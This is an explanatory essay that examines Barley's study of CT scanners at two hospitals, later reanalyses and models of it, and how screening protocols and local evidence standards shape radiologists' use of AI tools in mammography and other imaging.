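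Radiologists who were new to the scanner sometimes asked for things that made no sense, or asked questions based on a mistake. By custom, technologists did not correct radiologists, so they used *clandestine teaching*, giving the right information without openly pointing out the error, to avoid offending the doctor.

*Role reversal* went further. Interpreting images was the one task radiologists had reserved for their profession, and they generally avoided discussing what an image meant with technologists. In urgent cases, however, inexperienced radiologists asked technologists what a scan showed, and the technologists offered interpretations. Some retellings exaggerate this. The Talking About Organizations notes describe the technologists as practically doing the diagnosis, but in Black and colleagues' account, the division of labour that followed left diagnosis with the doctors and the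 running of the machine with the technologists.

In a third script, *blaming the technologist*, the radiologist mistook a scanner malfunction for the technologist's incompetence. The technologist would say that the machine was at fault, and the radiologist would reject the explanation.

The technologists came to believe that the radiologists "knew less than they rightfully should". The radiologists were not used to people doubting their knowledge. They worried about making a serious mistake, the computer baffled them, and they became hostile. Both sides then looked for ways to avoid these encounters. Technologists began making routine decisions without consulting anyone, and radiologists spent more time in their office, away from the technologists and the scanner.

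The technologists at Suburban gained a great deal of autonomy in two different ways. For three weeks an experienced radiologist gave them discretion because he trusted them, and then inexperienced radiologists left decisions to them because they were uncomfortable being in the room.

### Urban

Unlike its two radiologists, Urban's technologists were beginners at body scanning, so the radiologists set out to train them by telling them what to do. In *direction giving*, a radiologist gave an instruction, usually without explaining why, and a technologist carried it out. The radiologists often made their preferences clear only after the technologist had acted.

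As the images came up, radiologists also contradicted instructions they had given a few minutes earlier. Barley called these reversals *countermands*. They may have had good medical grounds, but a technologist who heard the reasons for neither instruction could not learn from the change. At other times a radiologist took over the console and ran the scan himself, a script Barley called *usurping the controls*.

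Urban's technologists responded with *direction seeking*, prompting the radiologist to tell them the next step. Suburban's technologists also asked questions, but they proposed an answer when they did. Over time, Huang notes, Urban's technologists asked less about the right course of action and more about what the particular radiologist preferred.

Barley thought these scripts reinforced one another. The technologists saw the radiologists' instructions as arbitrary and believed the radiologists could say whatever they liked, so they kept asking questions even when they might have worked out the answers themselves. The radiologists took the constant questions as a sign that the technologists were making no effort to learn, and tightened their control.

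After four weeks the radiologists tried to change the pattern. They decided to stay out of the scanning area, hoping that the technologists would become independent, and put them on staggered two-week shifts. The technologists now had to choose between acting alone, which risked a mistake, and asking for help, which made them look ignorant. They had found no method in the instructions they had received, and they mostly asked, which meant walking to the radiologists' office and interrupting them.

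The radiologists became irritated and answered with sarcasm. *Unexpected criticisms* became typical in these two weeks, as did *accusatory questions*, which implied that the technologist should have known better. At the end of the sixth week the radiologists gave up and returned to the scanning area. Direction giving, countermands, usurping the controls and direction seeking then resumed, much as before.

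Doctors withdrew to their office at both hospitals. At Suburban the technologists took over the routine decisions, but at Urban they followed the doctors down the corridor, and the doctors went on making most of the decisions. The doctors' absence alone therefore doesn't explain why decisions moved to the technologists at Suburban.

Urban's pattern lasted until day 105. The department then transferred four of the eight technologists out of CT, choosing the ones the radiologists considered least competent. The two experienced radiologists resumed duties elsewhere in radiology, and radiologists new to CT began rotating through.

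Suburban had made much the same change to its radiologists on day 21, which had led to clandestine teaching and blame, but at Urban the newcomers asked for help openly. In *technical consultation*, a radiologist asked a technologist how to do something, reversing the usual direction seeking. In *mutual execution*, they asked for and followed each other's directions during a single scan. The technologists gained discretion, and both groups learned more about the machine.

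But even in this last phase, Huang reports, the technologists kept a deep respect for the radiologists' profession, because they had become used to depending on them over the previous fifteen weeks. The radiologists stayed in the scanning area and continued to guide the work.

### Who made the decisions

Barley ended his analysis with graphs of the share of operational decisions that radiologists made at each hospital over time. Operational decisions are about how to carry out the scan rather than what the images mean.

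Radiologists at Suburban made most of these decisions at first, but technologists took over a significant part of them after the staffing change. Radiologists at Urban made a high percentage from the start and conducted many of the scans themselves. Technologists there began to make an appreciable portion only after day 105. Barley described Suburban as more "decentralised" because people lower in the hierarchy had come to make decisions that people higher up had made before. Urban was more "centralised" because its doctors kept more of their traditional authority throughout the 37 weeks.

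The abstract of *Technology as an occasion for structuring* reports that similar structuring processes "led to divergent forms of organization". At both hospitals, the scanner disrupted established roles, new scripts replaced the old ones, and technologists ended up with more discretion than they had at the start. The hospitals differed in how much discretion technologists had, how soon they got it, and how radiologists and technologists worked together. Barley attributed these differences largely to the distribution of expertise and each department's own history.

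A low share of decisions by doctors in the graphs does not necessarily mean that the two occupations cooperated well. Black and colleagues argue that a single scale from centralised to decentralised misses differences that Barley himself observed. They sort the phases into three patterns. They class Suburban's first phase and Urban's last as collaboration, because both occupations were learning about CT. In Urban's first three phases, the doctors dominated and the technologists learned little. In Suburban's second phase, the occupations separated. Technologists ran scans without much insight into how the images served the diagnosis, and doctors learned less about the machine because they stayed away from it.

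On this reading, the more decentralised hospital ended up with the less cooperative arrangement. AcaWiki's summary likewise contrasts a department where doctors and technicians worked side by side with one where they worked apart. Counting decisions or listing who performs which task would not show this difference.

Barley fitted regressions to the percentages because the graphs alone could not show whether the two curves differed by more than random variation. According to Hunter's (2003) reanalysis from MIT's business school, *Same Technology, Different Outcome?*, Barley reported that the departments decentralised at different rates and went through different numbers of phases.

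The simplest model of this kind for one hospital, with one staffing change, looks like this:

*p*<sub>t</sub> = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·*D*<sub>t</sub> + *d*·(*D*<sub>t</sub>·*t*) + error

Here *p*<sub>t</sub> is the share of decisions that radiologists make on day *t*, *a* is the level at the start, and *b* is the change per day. The dummy *D*<sub>t</sub> equals 0 before the staffing change and 1 after it. The coefficient *c* measures a sudden change in level, and *d* measures a change in the daily rate. Two hospitals decentralise at different rates if their slopes differ. A hospital has entered a new phase, in the statistical sense, if the dummy for that phase improves the fit by more than chance would.

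Hunter objected to how Barley had done this, arguing in part that Barley had left out, wrongly specified or misinterpreted some of the dummy variables. A dummy variable can represent a shift in level on a certain date, but it can also absorb a lasting, unmeasured difference between two departments. An analyst who confuses the two can draw the wrong conclusion from either.

The other objection was that Barley had used the raw proportions. Proportions are awkward in a linear regression because they cannot go below 0 or above 1, and because they vary less from day to day near those limits. With 20 decisions a day, the standard deviation of the daily share made by radiologists is about 11 percentage points if they make half the decisions on average, but about 5 points if they make 95% of them. The usual remedy is the arcsine transformation, which replaces *p* with the arcsine of its square root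 and makes the variation roughly equal across the whole range.

The transformation can change which hospital seems to be moving faster. A fall from 95% to 85% is a change of about 0.17 on the new scale, compared with about 0.10 for a fall from 60% to 50%. Small changes at a hospital where doctors make nearly all the decisions, such as Urban early on, therefore count for more than in the raw figures.

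The journal version of the reanalysis, *Same technology, different outcome?* (Hunter, 2010), combined the arcsine transformation with fewer dummies and replaced Barley's straight lines with a power curve. A straight line assumes the same change every day. A power curve allows for a large early change that tails off, as is common when people are learning. It can also follow a steep early drop that would need an extra phase if described with straight lines, so the choice of curve may itself account for some of the difference in the number of phases. With these assumptions, Hunter found that the two departments did not decentralise at different rates or pass through different numbers of distinct phases.

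This seriously weakens the statistical part of Barley's claim. The number of phases and the speed of change depend on modelling choices, and Hunter's seem at least as reasonable as Barley's. Hunter recommends that researchers state in advance their standard for calling two outcomes "different", which would have helped here.

The reanalysis does less to weaken the claim that matters for measuring occupations, which is about levels rather than rates of change. Suppose, with invented figures, that radiologists' share of decisions falls by one percentage point a week at both hospitals, starting from 60% at one and 90% at the other, and that both hospitals go through the same number of phases. After 30 weeks, radiologists still make 30% of the decisions at the first hospital and 60% at the second. Equal slopes in a regression therefore don't show that the two hospitals divide labour in the same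 way.

The reanalysis also does not affect Barley's observations of what people did, because these do not depend on the shape of a curve. The staffing changes happened on particular days, Urban's radiologists went to their office and came back, and technologists at one hospital proposed answers while those at the other asked for orders. These observations do depend on Barley's judgement, and another fieldworker might have grouped the exchanges into different scripts.

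The difference between the hospitals also depends on when it is measured. On day 60, technologists were making many of the routine decisions at Suburban, while radiologists were making most of them at Urban. A survey that day would have assigned the task of choosing scan settings to a different occupation at each. By week 20, Urban's technologists also had a real share of the task, and the same survey would probably have found a smaller gap.

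## Why the two hospitals diverged

Barley attributes the difference between Urban and Suburban to structuring, a gradual process. A new machine changes some tasks, so people who used to do their part alone now need something from each other. Both learn what to expect next time from how one asks and the other answers. After enough repetition, these expectations amount to a division of labour, even if nobody decided on it.

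X-ray departments had few such occasions. Black and colleagues give the example of an arm X-ray, for which the technologist could take the standard four images in fixed positions without consulting anyone. CT mixed the two groups' skills, which gave the technologist and the radiologist a reason to talk during the job. Who asked and who answered depended partly on who knew more, and each exchange could change that a little.

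The sociologist Anthony Giddens used the term "duality of structure" for the idea that people draw on a social order when they act and also produce it through their actions. Radiologists' authority shaped the first conversations at the scanner, and those conversations then reinforced that authority at Urban and weakened it somewhat at Suburban. Black and colleagues point out that what counts as fixed depends on the length of the study. Doctors earn the right to diagnose over years of medical school and residency, but a technologist can learn to run a scanner in months. During the nine months of Barley's study, the right to diagnose hardly changed, while control of the scanner was open to change.

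### Tasks, then roles, then networks

In a 1990 article, Barley proposed an order in which such changes spread. He used the anthropologist S. F. Nadel's distinction between two parts of a role. The nonrelational part is what a person does and how, such as running a scan or typing a letter. The relational part is how the person deals with others, such as whether a technologist waits for orders. A new machine affects the nonrelational part at once. If the new tasks give people different reasons to approach each other, the relational part may also change, and eventually the organisation's social network, meaning who deals with whom, may change too.

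Barley compared traditional X-ray equipment with computerised machines such as ultrasound and CT in two radiology departments. In *Why the Internet Makes Buying a Car Less Loathsome* (2015), he recalls that technologists on the computerised machines could not produce usable pictures without interpreting them along the way. They came to work more collaboratively with radiologists and gained autonomy. The departments eventually split in two, with administrators running a hierarchical main department and radiologists running the computerised areas more collegially.

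In 1986 Barley stressed how differently two hospitals responded to the same type of scanner, which fits a little awkwardly with his emphasis in 1990 on what computerised machines had in common. Both can be true if the machine sets a general direction and the staff determine how far and how fast a department moves. Technologists did end up with more discretion at both hospitals. But on this reading, economists who work with averages are partly right, because part of the scanner's effect was the same in both places.

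The order of the steps also implies that a technology can change tasks a great deal without changing an organisation much. Barley discusses when this happens in *Work and Technological Change* (2020), and his favourite example is university administrative assistants. In the 1980s they typed letters and manuscripts for professors. Professors now do their own typing, and the assistants maintain websites and manage accounts on spreadsheets. Barley thinks the relationship between the two groups has stayed roughly the same.

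An academic discussing the chapter in *Flipping the Script* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2021) disputes this. He would consider it insulting to ask an assistant to type for him, but he expects help with room bookings, so what academics and assistants owe each other has changed. He suspects that Barley thinks of role relations mainly as power relations. If expectations count too, the theory applies to more cases but is harder to test, since almost any new task changes what people can expect of each other.

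The example also shows a limit of Barley's approach. Barley notes that universities now employ fewer administrative assistants because documents take less work and professors do some of it themselves. A labour economist would regard that as a major effect of word processing, but someone who looked only at role relations would conclude that little had changed.

Other cases fit the theory better. Barley describes a firm that helped independent insurance agents compare policies and gave them an online tool for generating quotes. The agents then had less reason to phone the firm's representatives. As calls became rarer and their tone changed, agents saw less benefit in working with the representatives. The tool removed a reason for people to consult each other, whereas CT added one.

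Barley's later fieldwork in two car dealerships was a harder test of the sequence. Salesmen on the floor haggled, while those in the internet department, talking by phone to customers who had found a car online, told them the price the dealer had paid and a fixed markup. The internet had changed the setting of the sale, because over the phone the salesman could no longer show off a car or fetch his manager to apply pressure, and the customer could hang up. It had not changed the salesman's tasks in the way that CT changed scanning, since neither side used it during the conversation.

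The internet script also turned out not to need the internet. Barley's team saw three internet salesmen use it with customers who had simply walked in, and all three conversations went smoothly. When a customer tried it on a floor salesman, the salesman became angry and eventually walked off. People with the same occupation in the same building were therefore doing the job in two ways, and the stronger party had more say over which one applied. (Four of the ten internet customers whom the team saw in person bought a car, against 8% on the floor, but they had already settled on a price, so this doesn't show that the internet script sells better.)

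Barley has since questioned the causal form of his 1990 theory, in which technology changes tasks, tasks change relations, and relations change networks. That sequence may suit a machine that arrives on a particular day, but it is a poorer fit for the internet, a changing collection of tools with no clear date of arrival. He also thinks that mapping networks shows who deals with whom but not how they treat each other, so he returned to scripts.

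### How much the machine settles

Earlier researchers thought that technology largely determines how an organisation works. Joan Woodward, who studied British manufacturers in the 1950s, held that each technology requires a suitable form of organisation. Charles Perrow wrote in a 1967 article on American hospitals that "technology is an independent variable" and that structure depends on it. From the 1980s, researchers responded by showing that people interpret and adapt machines, and that the same machine can lead to different results.

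*What's Under Construction Here?* (Leonardi and Barley, 2010) argues that this reaction went too far, because researchers focused so much on how people shape technology that they stopped asking how a general move to computers was changing work. Barley's CT study was one of the reaction's starting points, so the criticism applies partly to researchers who followed him.

Leonardi and Barley (2008) distinguish whether physical things or ideas drive change from whether the result is inevitable, two questions that people often merge. Harry Braverman, a critic of modern management, thought machines would inevitably deskill workers, but he blamed managers' ideology. Most ergonomists take the physical design of equipment seriously without thinking its effects are inevitable. So the scanner's physical properties could matter at both hospitals without determining who would choose the settings. They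 made it hard to keep the arrangement used for X-rays, in which one group made the pictures and the other read them, but left several other arrangements possible.

Hunter, who challenged Barley's statistics, recommends much the same approach. He wants researchers to account for a technology's observable properties and the context of its use, and to assume by default that outcomes will differ between organisations.

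An explanation based on context is weak unless it specifies which contexts lead to which outcomes. Barley suggested that the distribution of expertise mattered most, and Black and colleagues expressed this suggestion in equations.

### A model of who learns what

Their model has a stock of operating knowledge for each group. *T* is the fraction of CT procedures the technologists know how to perform, and *D* is the same fraction for the doctors. People learn by making decisions, and the groups' relative knowledge determines who gets to make them.

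If technologists know a procedure, doctors leave it to them, even when the doctors know it too. If only the doctors know it, they do it themselves. If neither group does, the doctors' share of these new procedures, *n*, depends on how much more they know:

*R* = *D* / *T*

*n* = *R*<sup>a</sup> / (1 + *R*<sup>a</sup>)

The exponent *a* describes how the department hands out unfamiliar work. When *a* is above 1, the department favours the more skilled group, and when *a* is below 1, the department gives the less skilled group more practice. Black and colleagues set it to 2, a mild preference for the more skilled group.

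The article prints the denominator as (1 + *R*)<sup>a</sup>, which must be a mistake. If both groups know the same amount (*R* = 1) and *a* = 2, that version gives doctors only a quarter of the new procedures instead of half. A larger *a* would also always reduce the doctors' share, even where they know far more. With the exponent on *R* alone (1 + *R*<sup>a</sup>), equal knowledge gives equal shares.

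The two groups' shares of all operating decisions are then:

technologists' share = *T* + (1 − *n*)(1 − *D*)(1 − *T*)

doctors' share = *D*(1 − *T*) + *n*(1 − *D*)(1 − *T*)

The shares add up to 1. Multiplying the fractions in this way assumes that the two groups' knowledge overlaps at random, which is a simplification. Each group's knowledge then moves towards its share of the decisions:

change in knowledge per day = (share of decisions − knowledge) / τ

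Here τ is the time it takes to accumulate operating knowledge. Read literally, this equation implies that doctors forget when technologists take over most of the decisions. Black and colleagues say that they left forgetting out, so the calculation below holds a group's knowledge constant wherever the equation would lower it.

In the model, doctors start at 0.5 in both hospitals. Technologists start at 0.3 at Suburban, because two of the four had experience, and at 0.1 at Urban. *R*, the ratio of the doctors' starting value to the technologists', is therefore 1.67 at Suburban and 5 at Urban. At Suburban, doctors take 74% of the procedures that are new to everyone, and technologists make 39% of all decisions (0.3 + 0.26 × 0.5 × 0.7). At Urban, doctors take 96% of the new procedures, and technologists make 12% of all decisions.

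If each step lasts half of τ, each group closes half the gap between its knowledge and its share of decisions in that step. In the first step, Suburban's technologists go from 30% to 35% and Urban's from 10% to 11%. The table continues from there, assuming no staff changes.

| Step | Suburban: technologists know | Suburban: doctors know | Suburban: decisions by technologists | Urban: technologists know | Urban: doctors know | Urban: decisions by technologists |
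|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 39% | 10% | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 35% | 55% | 43% | 11% | 69% | 12% |
| 2 | 39% | 56% | 47% | 11% | 79% | 12% |
| 4 | 48% | 56% | 57% | 12% | 86% | 12% |
| 8 | 67% | 56% | 75% | 12% | 88% | 12% |

The doctors start with the same knowledge in both hospitals, but the difference between the two groups of technologists grows from 20 percentage points to 55. Suburban's technologists get enough practice to be trusted with more. Urban's doctors get nearly all the practice, so they pull further ahead of their technologists and have even more reason to keep the new procedures for themselves. This pattern, called professional dominance, is the one seen in Urban's first fifteen weeks, and it can develop without ill will on either side.

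The table also confirms that the exponent is in the wrong place in the printed formula. With the formula as printed, Urban's technologists would be making 67% of the decisions by step 8, but in Black and colleagues' simulation they hardly learn at all.

These results depend heavily on the starting values, which Black and colleagues inferred from Barley's descriptions because he did not measure anyone's knowledge. If Urban's technologists start at 20% instead of 10%, they make 37% of the decisions by step 8. A department could therefore end up almost anywhere between the two hospitals, so Suburban and Urban are probably better seen as points on a range than as two types.

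### When the doctors leave the room

Operating knowledge alone cannot explain why Suburban's doctors later withdrew to their office, so Black and colleagues also include each group's diagnostic knowledge in their model. Doctors bring a good deal of it from medical school, while technologists can learn only a limited amount on the job. Doctors must take part in the scanning for either group to learn how disease appears on CT images.

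Black and colleagues add to their model the threat of role reversal, which is the fraction of diagnostic knowledge that technologists have and doctors lack. As it grows, doctors spend less time in the scanning room. Black and colleagues assume this relationship is steep, so a few awkward moments are enough to keep doctors away. Once they leave, the result is occupational separation, in which neither group learns more about diagnosis from CT and the doctors never close the knowledge gap that made them uncomfortable.

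In the simulation, similar changes of staff had such different effects because the technologists at the two hospitals had learned different amounts by the time the new radiologists arrived. By day 21, Suburban's technologists had worked with a radiologist who talked to them at length about disease and interpretation, and they knew things about CT pictures that the incoming radiologists did not. Urban's doctors had kept nearly all the practice for themselves, so by day 105 the technologists had too little diagnostic knowledge to embarrass the new radiologists, who stayed and learned alongside them. The doctors' fifteen weeks of dominance had helped make this collaboration possible.

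No pattern of "technologist dominance" appears, because doctors can always walk out. Black and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the doctors' authority, and that they cannot say what would happen where power is more equal or three occupations are involved.

They then ran the model from nine combinations of starting knowledge. What they call total practical knowledge combines technologists' operating knowledge with doctors' diagnostic knowledge. The next table gives it as a percentage of the maximum after nine simulated months.

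| Doctors' initial CT knowledge | Technologists start low | Technologists start medium | Technologists start high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 55% | 75% |
| Medium | 56% | 98% | 85% |
| High | 55% | 81% | 96% |

Knowledge ends up highest when the two groups start with equal expertise. Two groups of beginners do slightly better than two groups of experts, and much better than expert doctors paired with beginners. If this is right, a hospital that hires the best available radiologist and has novices run the machine may be making a mistake. Black and colleagues suggest training both groups together, as some hospitals have done with simulated operations for surgical teams.

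The result for beginners needs some caution, though, because people in the model learn from practice without making mistakes. The measure also covers only the end of the period, so it leaves out what happens to patients while two groups of novices learn. The model could not include the quality of the diagnoses because Barley's material has no information on it.

Black and colleagues also fitted the model to the cases it explains, by comparing simulations with Barley's account and revising the equations. They added the threat of role reversal because the simpler version could not produce occupational separation. The final version reproduces both hospitals, which shows that the explanation is coherent and that differences in expertise could have been enough to cause the divergence, but this is hardly a test. A test would measure both groups' knowledge in new departments before the machine arrived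 and predict who would end up making the decisions.

The model assumes that doctors willingly hand over whatever technologists can do, which its makers admit may seem generous. Another possible explanation is that Urban's doctors simply liked being in control. The two cases don't rule this out, because Urban's technologists knew so little at first that willing and unwilling doctors would have behaved in much the same way.

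### What two hospitals can establish

Barley's two hospitals refute the claim that a scanner always leads to the same division of labour, but they are much weaker evidence of how common the difference is. If there were only two ways of dividing the work and Barley had drawn his hospitals at random, an even split among all hospitals would have given him a mismatched pair 50% of the time, and a 90–10 split 18% of the time. A mismatched pair is therefore only about three times as likely when practice is evenly split as when it is nearly uniform. In fact, he chose the hospitals himself for their similarity, so the pair is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

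Two cases are also weak evidence about causes, because any difference between the hospitals could explain why they diverged. Urban had eight technologists, who worked staggered shifts, and Suburban had four. Individual personalities may have mattered too. The changes within each hospital help identify causes, because the staff changed while the building, the machine and most of the habits stayed the same. Suburban's change is fairly clean evidence that expertise mattered. Urban's is less clean because the hospital moved out its four weakest technologists when it brought in new radiologists.

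Barley cites a larger comparison for another technology, a study by Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano of 16 hospitals that adopted minimally invasive heart surgery. Adoption succeeded where surgeons, nurses, technicians and anaesthetists came to work together less hierarchically. But the study is about whether adoption succeeded rather than who did which tasks, so it doesn't provide the missing frequencies for CT.

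### Whether the differences last

Barley may have studied the two departments before CT work had settled, when it had no certification of its own and few standard procedures. As training spread, the gap in expertise that led Urban and Suburban to diverge should have narrowed.

The equations also imply that Urban would eventually resemble Suburban, because its technologists keep learning a little as long as the doctors do not know everything. From step 8, however, the technologists would need about sixty more steps to gain another ten percentage points of knowledge. Outside training or a change of staff would make a difference much sooner.

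This is hard to check against what happened, because neither Hunter nor Black and colleagues returned to the hospitals. Both worked from Barley's 1986 material. The best recent evidence on roles, the 2026 survey of lung-screening centres, suggests that the occupation responsible for setting up the CT protocol still varies between centres. But the centres were in many countries, so some of that variation may come from national rules about who may do what, whereas Barley's two hospitals were in the same state.

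Other research shows that CT practice varies, but not who is responsible. *Hospitals vary widely in rate of CT scanning* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2016) reports an analysis of more than 700,000 scans at 30 children's hospitals between 2009 and 2013, which found large differences in how often they used CT. *Some CT Scans Deliver Too Much Radiation, Researchers Say* (KFF Health News) covers Medicare rules that took effect in 2025 and require hospitals and imaging centres to collect and share more information about the radiation their scanners emit. But radiation doses don't show how a department divides its work, because two departments could differ in one and not the other.

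There is little evidence on whether differences in roles persist or fade. If they do fade, occupation-level averages will describe an old technology better than a new one, and exposure scores mostly cover new technologies.

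## How standards, protocols and authority change the same task

Barley's two hospitals diverged largely because their staff started with different levels of expertise. Workplaces with equally expert staff can also do the same task differently. Their protocols may assign it to two people in one workplace and one person in another. Their staff may have different standards for what counts as good evidence or good enough work. And different people may have the authority to settle disagreements or decide who does what.

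Standards, protocols and authority overlap, since a protocol often sets a standard and somebody needs authority to change it. They are still worth separating, because a task list can include some of them and not others. A written rule about how many doctors must read an X-ray is easy to list, but a radiologist's sense of when to trust a computer is not.

### One reader or two

Screening programmes take mammograms (breast X-rays) of large numbers of mostly healthy women, and radiologists decide whom to call back for more tests. In Europe two radiologists normally read each examination. Germany's programme requires two independent readers, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the United States there is usually one reader, according to *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*, a page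 from ScreenPoint Medical, which sells software to both markets.

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used that company's software, Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report on nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read each examination in the control group. In the other group, Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 9 or below, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists were instructed to look at these marks only after reading the image themselves, and they made every final decision.

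The software gave a score of 10 to 3,800 of the 53,043 examinations in its group, or 7.2%. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in that group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They also found more cancers in the software group, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took longer to measure. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, either because screening missed them or because they were not yet visible. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to test whether the rate with the software was no more than 20% higher than the control group's. The 95% confidence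 interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.65 to 1.18, just inside that limit. The lower rate could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that dropping most second readings did no serious harm. Screening with the software also caught a larger share of the cancers present, 80.5% against 73.8%.

The reduction in readings depends on the old protocol as well as on the software. Let *b* be the number of readings per examination before the software arrives, and let *h* be the share of examinations that get a second reading afterwards. If a radiologist still reads every examination at least once, then

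share of readings saved = 1 − (1 + *h*) / *b*

With two readers and MASAI's *h* of 0.072, the saving is 1 − 1.072/2, or about 46%. The trial's actual saving was slightly lower, mainly because both groups also held about 2,000 consensus meetings, where two radiologists re-examined a difficult case. With one reader, the same rule gives 1 − 1.072, or −7%, so an American clinic that copied the Swedish protocol exactly would need 7% more readings. If it dropped the second readings altogether, *h* would be zero and the clinic would save no readings.

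A clinic with one reader per examination could still save time if the software made each reading quicker, but MASAI measured the number of readings, not how long they took. The clinic could also let the software clear some images without a doctor, which may already be technically feasible. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, software alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists, with a ratio of 0.98. A rule about who must look sets the minimum of one reading per examination, and a regulator or hospital could change that rule without any change in the software.

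Other programmes have added AI to different protocols. The Danish figures below come from the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the Korean ones from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the rest from Hernström and colleagues.

| Country | Human readers with AI | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | Change in reading workload |
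|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | One, or two for the highest-risk 7% | 5.0 and 6.4 | 44% less |
| Denmark | AI-assisted version of double reading | 7.0 and 8.2 | 34% less |
| Spain (mammograms only) | Two for every examination | 5.7 and 8.1 | No reduction |
| South Korea | One for every examination | 5.0 and 5.7 | No second reading to save |

Only the Swedish study used random assignment, and the Spanish researchers compared their patients with a matched group from earlier years. Still, detection rose in all four countries, while the labour saving ranged from nothing to almost half. Hernström and colleagues cite the Spanish study among their references on Transpara, so the difference between Spain and Sweden probably has more to do with the protocol than the product.

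The position of the software in the protocol may also affect how many cancers radiologists find. In MASAI, radiologists could see the risk score while they read. Hernström and colleagues intended this to make them more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. Detection rose by only 4–5% in studies in Sweden and Hungary that added AI to a single reading at a later stage. Hernström and colleagues think the protocol, the software or both could explain the difference.

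Suppose a rater were asked, as for the 2023 scores, whether the software halves the time needed to "read screening mammograms". In a Swedish department, the work per examination fell by 44%, just short of half. A rater thinking of one radiologist in front of one image would have no reason to expect any saving, and the American figure would also be about zero. So the rating depends on whether "the task" means one reading or all the reading an examination needs, and that amount depends on the protocol.

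A good task list could record whether a country's rules call for a second reading of screening mammograms, because those rules are written down and mostly national. A Swedish list could include the second reading as a separate task, which software can largely remove, and an American list would leave it out. It would be a mistake to apply one country's score to the other. But a list could not record how closely radiologists follow such rules. MASAI's protocol required radiologists to recall women in the riskiest 1% or so of examinations unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 38.9% of these women, so they made an exception in most cases.

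### What radiologists accept as evidence

The radiologists in MASAI had reasons for overruling the software, but departments in the same building can differ in which reasons they accept. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied three departments of a large American teaching hospital from January 2019. They watched 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months, recorded over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews.

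Each department had its own AI tool. One marked possible nodules (small lumps) on CT scans of the lungs, one marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and one estimated a child's bone age, a measure of skeletal maturity, from an X-ray of the hand. All three used neural networks, had good published results and provided no explanation for their output. In each department, radiologists formed their own opinion, looked at the AI's result and then decided, and they could overrule the tool. In all three departments, the tool's result differed from the radiologists' opinion in most cases.

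| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What radiologists relied on | Many thin CT slices from different angles, and older scans | Mammograms, older images, the patient's history and sometimes ultrasound | One hand X-ray and a textbook of standard images |
| Working conditions | High workload, with time for repeated checks | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight bone ages among 40–50 other diagnoses |
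| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the marked area and often changed their opinion | Glanced at the marked area and dismissed it | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept their opinion |

The chest radiologists accepted a mark from the tool if they could find independent support for it. They zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared the area with older scans. When the tool marked three places that one radiologist had not flagged, he checked each one, accepted two and rejected the third. Another radiologist waited for a technician to fix the tool before finishing her report, and reluctantly went ahead without it when she learned the system was down.

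The breast radiologists had several kinds of evidence too, but they had years of experience with the tool's marks turning out to be harmless tissue. One complained that the tool marked some calcium deposits but not others that looked identical to her. They also did not treat the absence of a mark as evidence. A radiologist who found something worrying would not cancel a biopsy (the removal of tissue for testing) just because the tool had not marked it.

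Lebovitz and colleagues describe a patient whom one radiologist had called back over a spot the tool had not flagged. A second radiologist examined the new images and judged the spot benign. A department that called back only patients with spots the tool had flagged might have spared the woman a second visit, but it might also have missed cancers in other women. The researchers had no long-term records to show which policy was better.

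Bone age had the least uncertainty to begin with. Radiologists compared the X-ray with standard pictures one year apart and chose the closest match, which they could show to anyone who asked. The tool gave more precise ages, such as 11 years 8 months, but one radiologist said that she would have no answer if someone asked how she knew this. Her standard was an answer she could justify to another doctor.

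A person rating tasks from their descriptions would probably have scored bone age highest of the three. The radiologists called it pattern recognition, and published studies had found that the tool agreed with paediatric radiologists on whether a child's bone age was normal or abnormal in over 95% of cases. Yet at this hospital its ages roughly matched the radiologists' in only about a third of cases, and it rarely changed their reports. The two figures are compatible because two readers can disagree about a child's bone age by a year and still agree that it is normal. In all three departments, the tools made radiologists spend longer on cases.

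This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local standards, because the departments differed in the diagnosis, the images and the tool as well as in what their members accepted as evidence. An economist could fairly reply that these are three tasks, which would have separate lines in a detailed list and should differ in exposure. Lebovitz and colleagues' explanation partly supports this reply. They suggest that radiologists investigate a tool's results when it reduces their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have other rich material to check it against. A task list could record the type of image and perhaps the typical time per case.

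But the hospital's decisions explain some of the difference. It set how many mammograms each radiologist had to read in a day. It also did not use an available feature of the bone-age tool, a map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the result. With that map or a lighter workload, the same radiologists might have treated the software differently. Lebovitz and colleagues found similar attitudes to AI in the three departments and similar use of the tools by senior and junior staff, so a survey of radiologists' opinions or experience would not have predicted the pattern either.

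The tools date from 2019, and later software is better. In MASAI, radiologists who read mammograms with newer software, under a protocol designed around it, found 29% more cancers. This makes it unlikely that breast radiologists are generally unwilling to use AI, and suggests that the American department's response came from its particular combination of software, time pressure and experience.

### Who can overrule the algorithm

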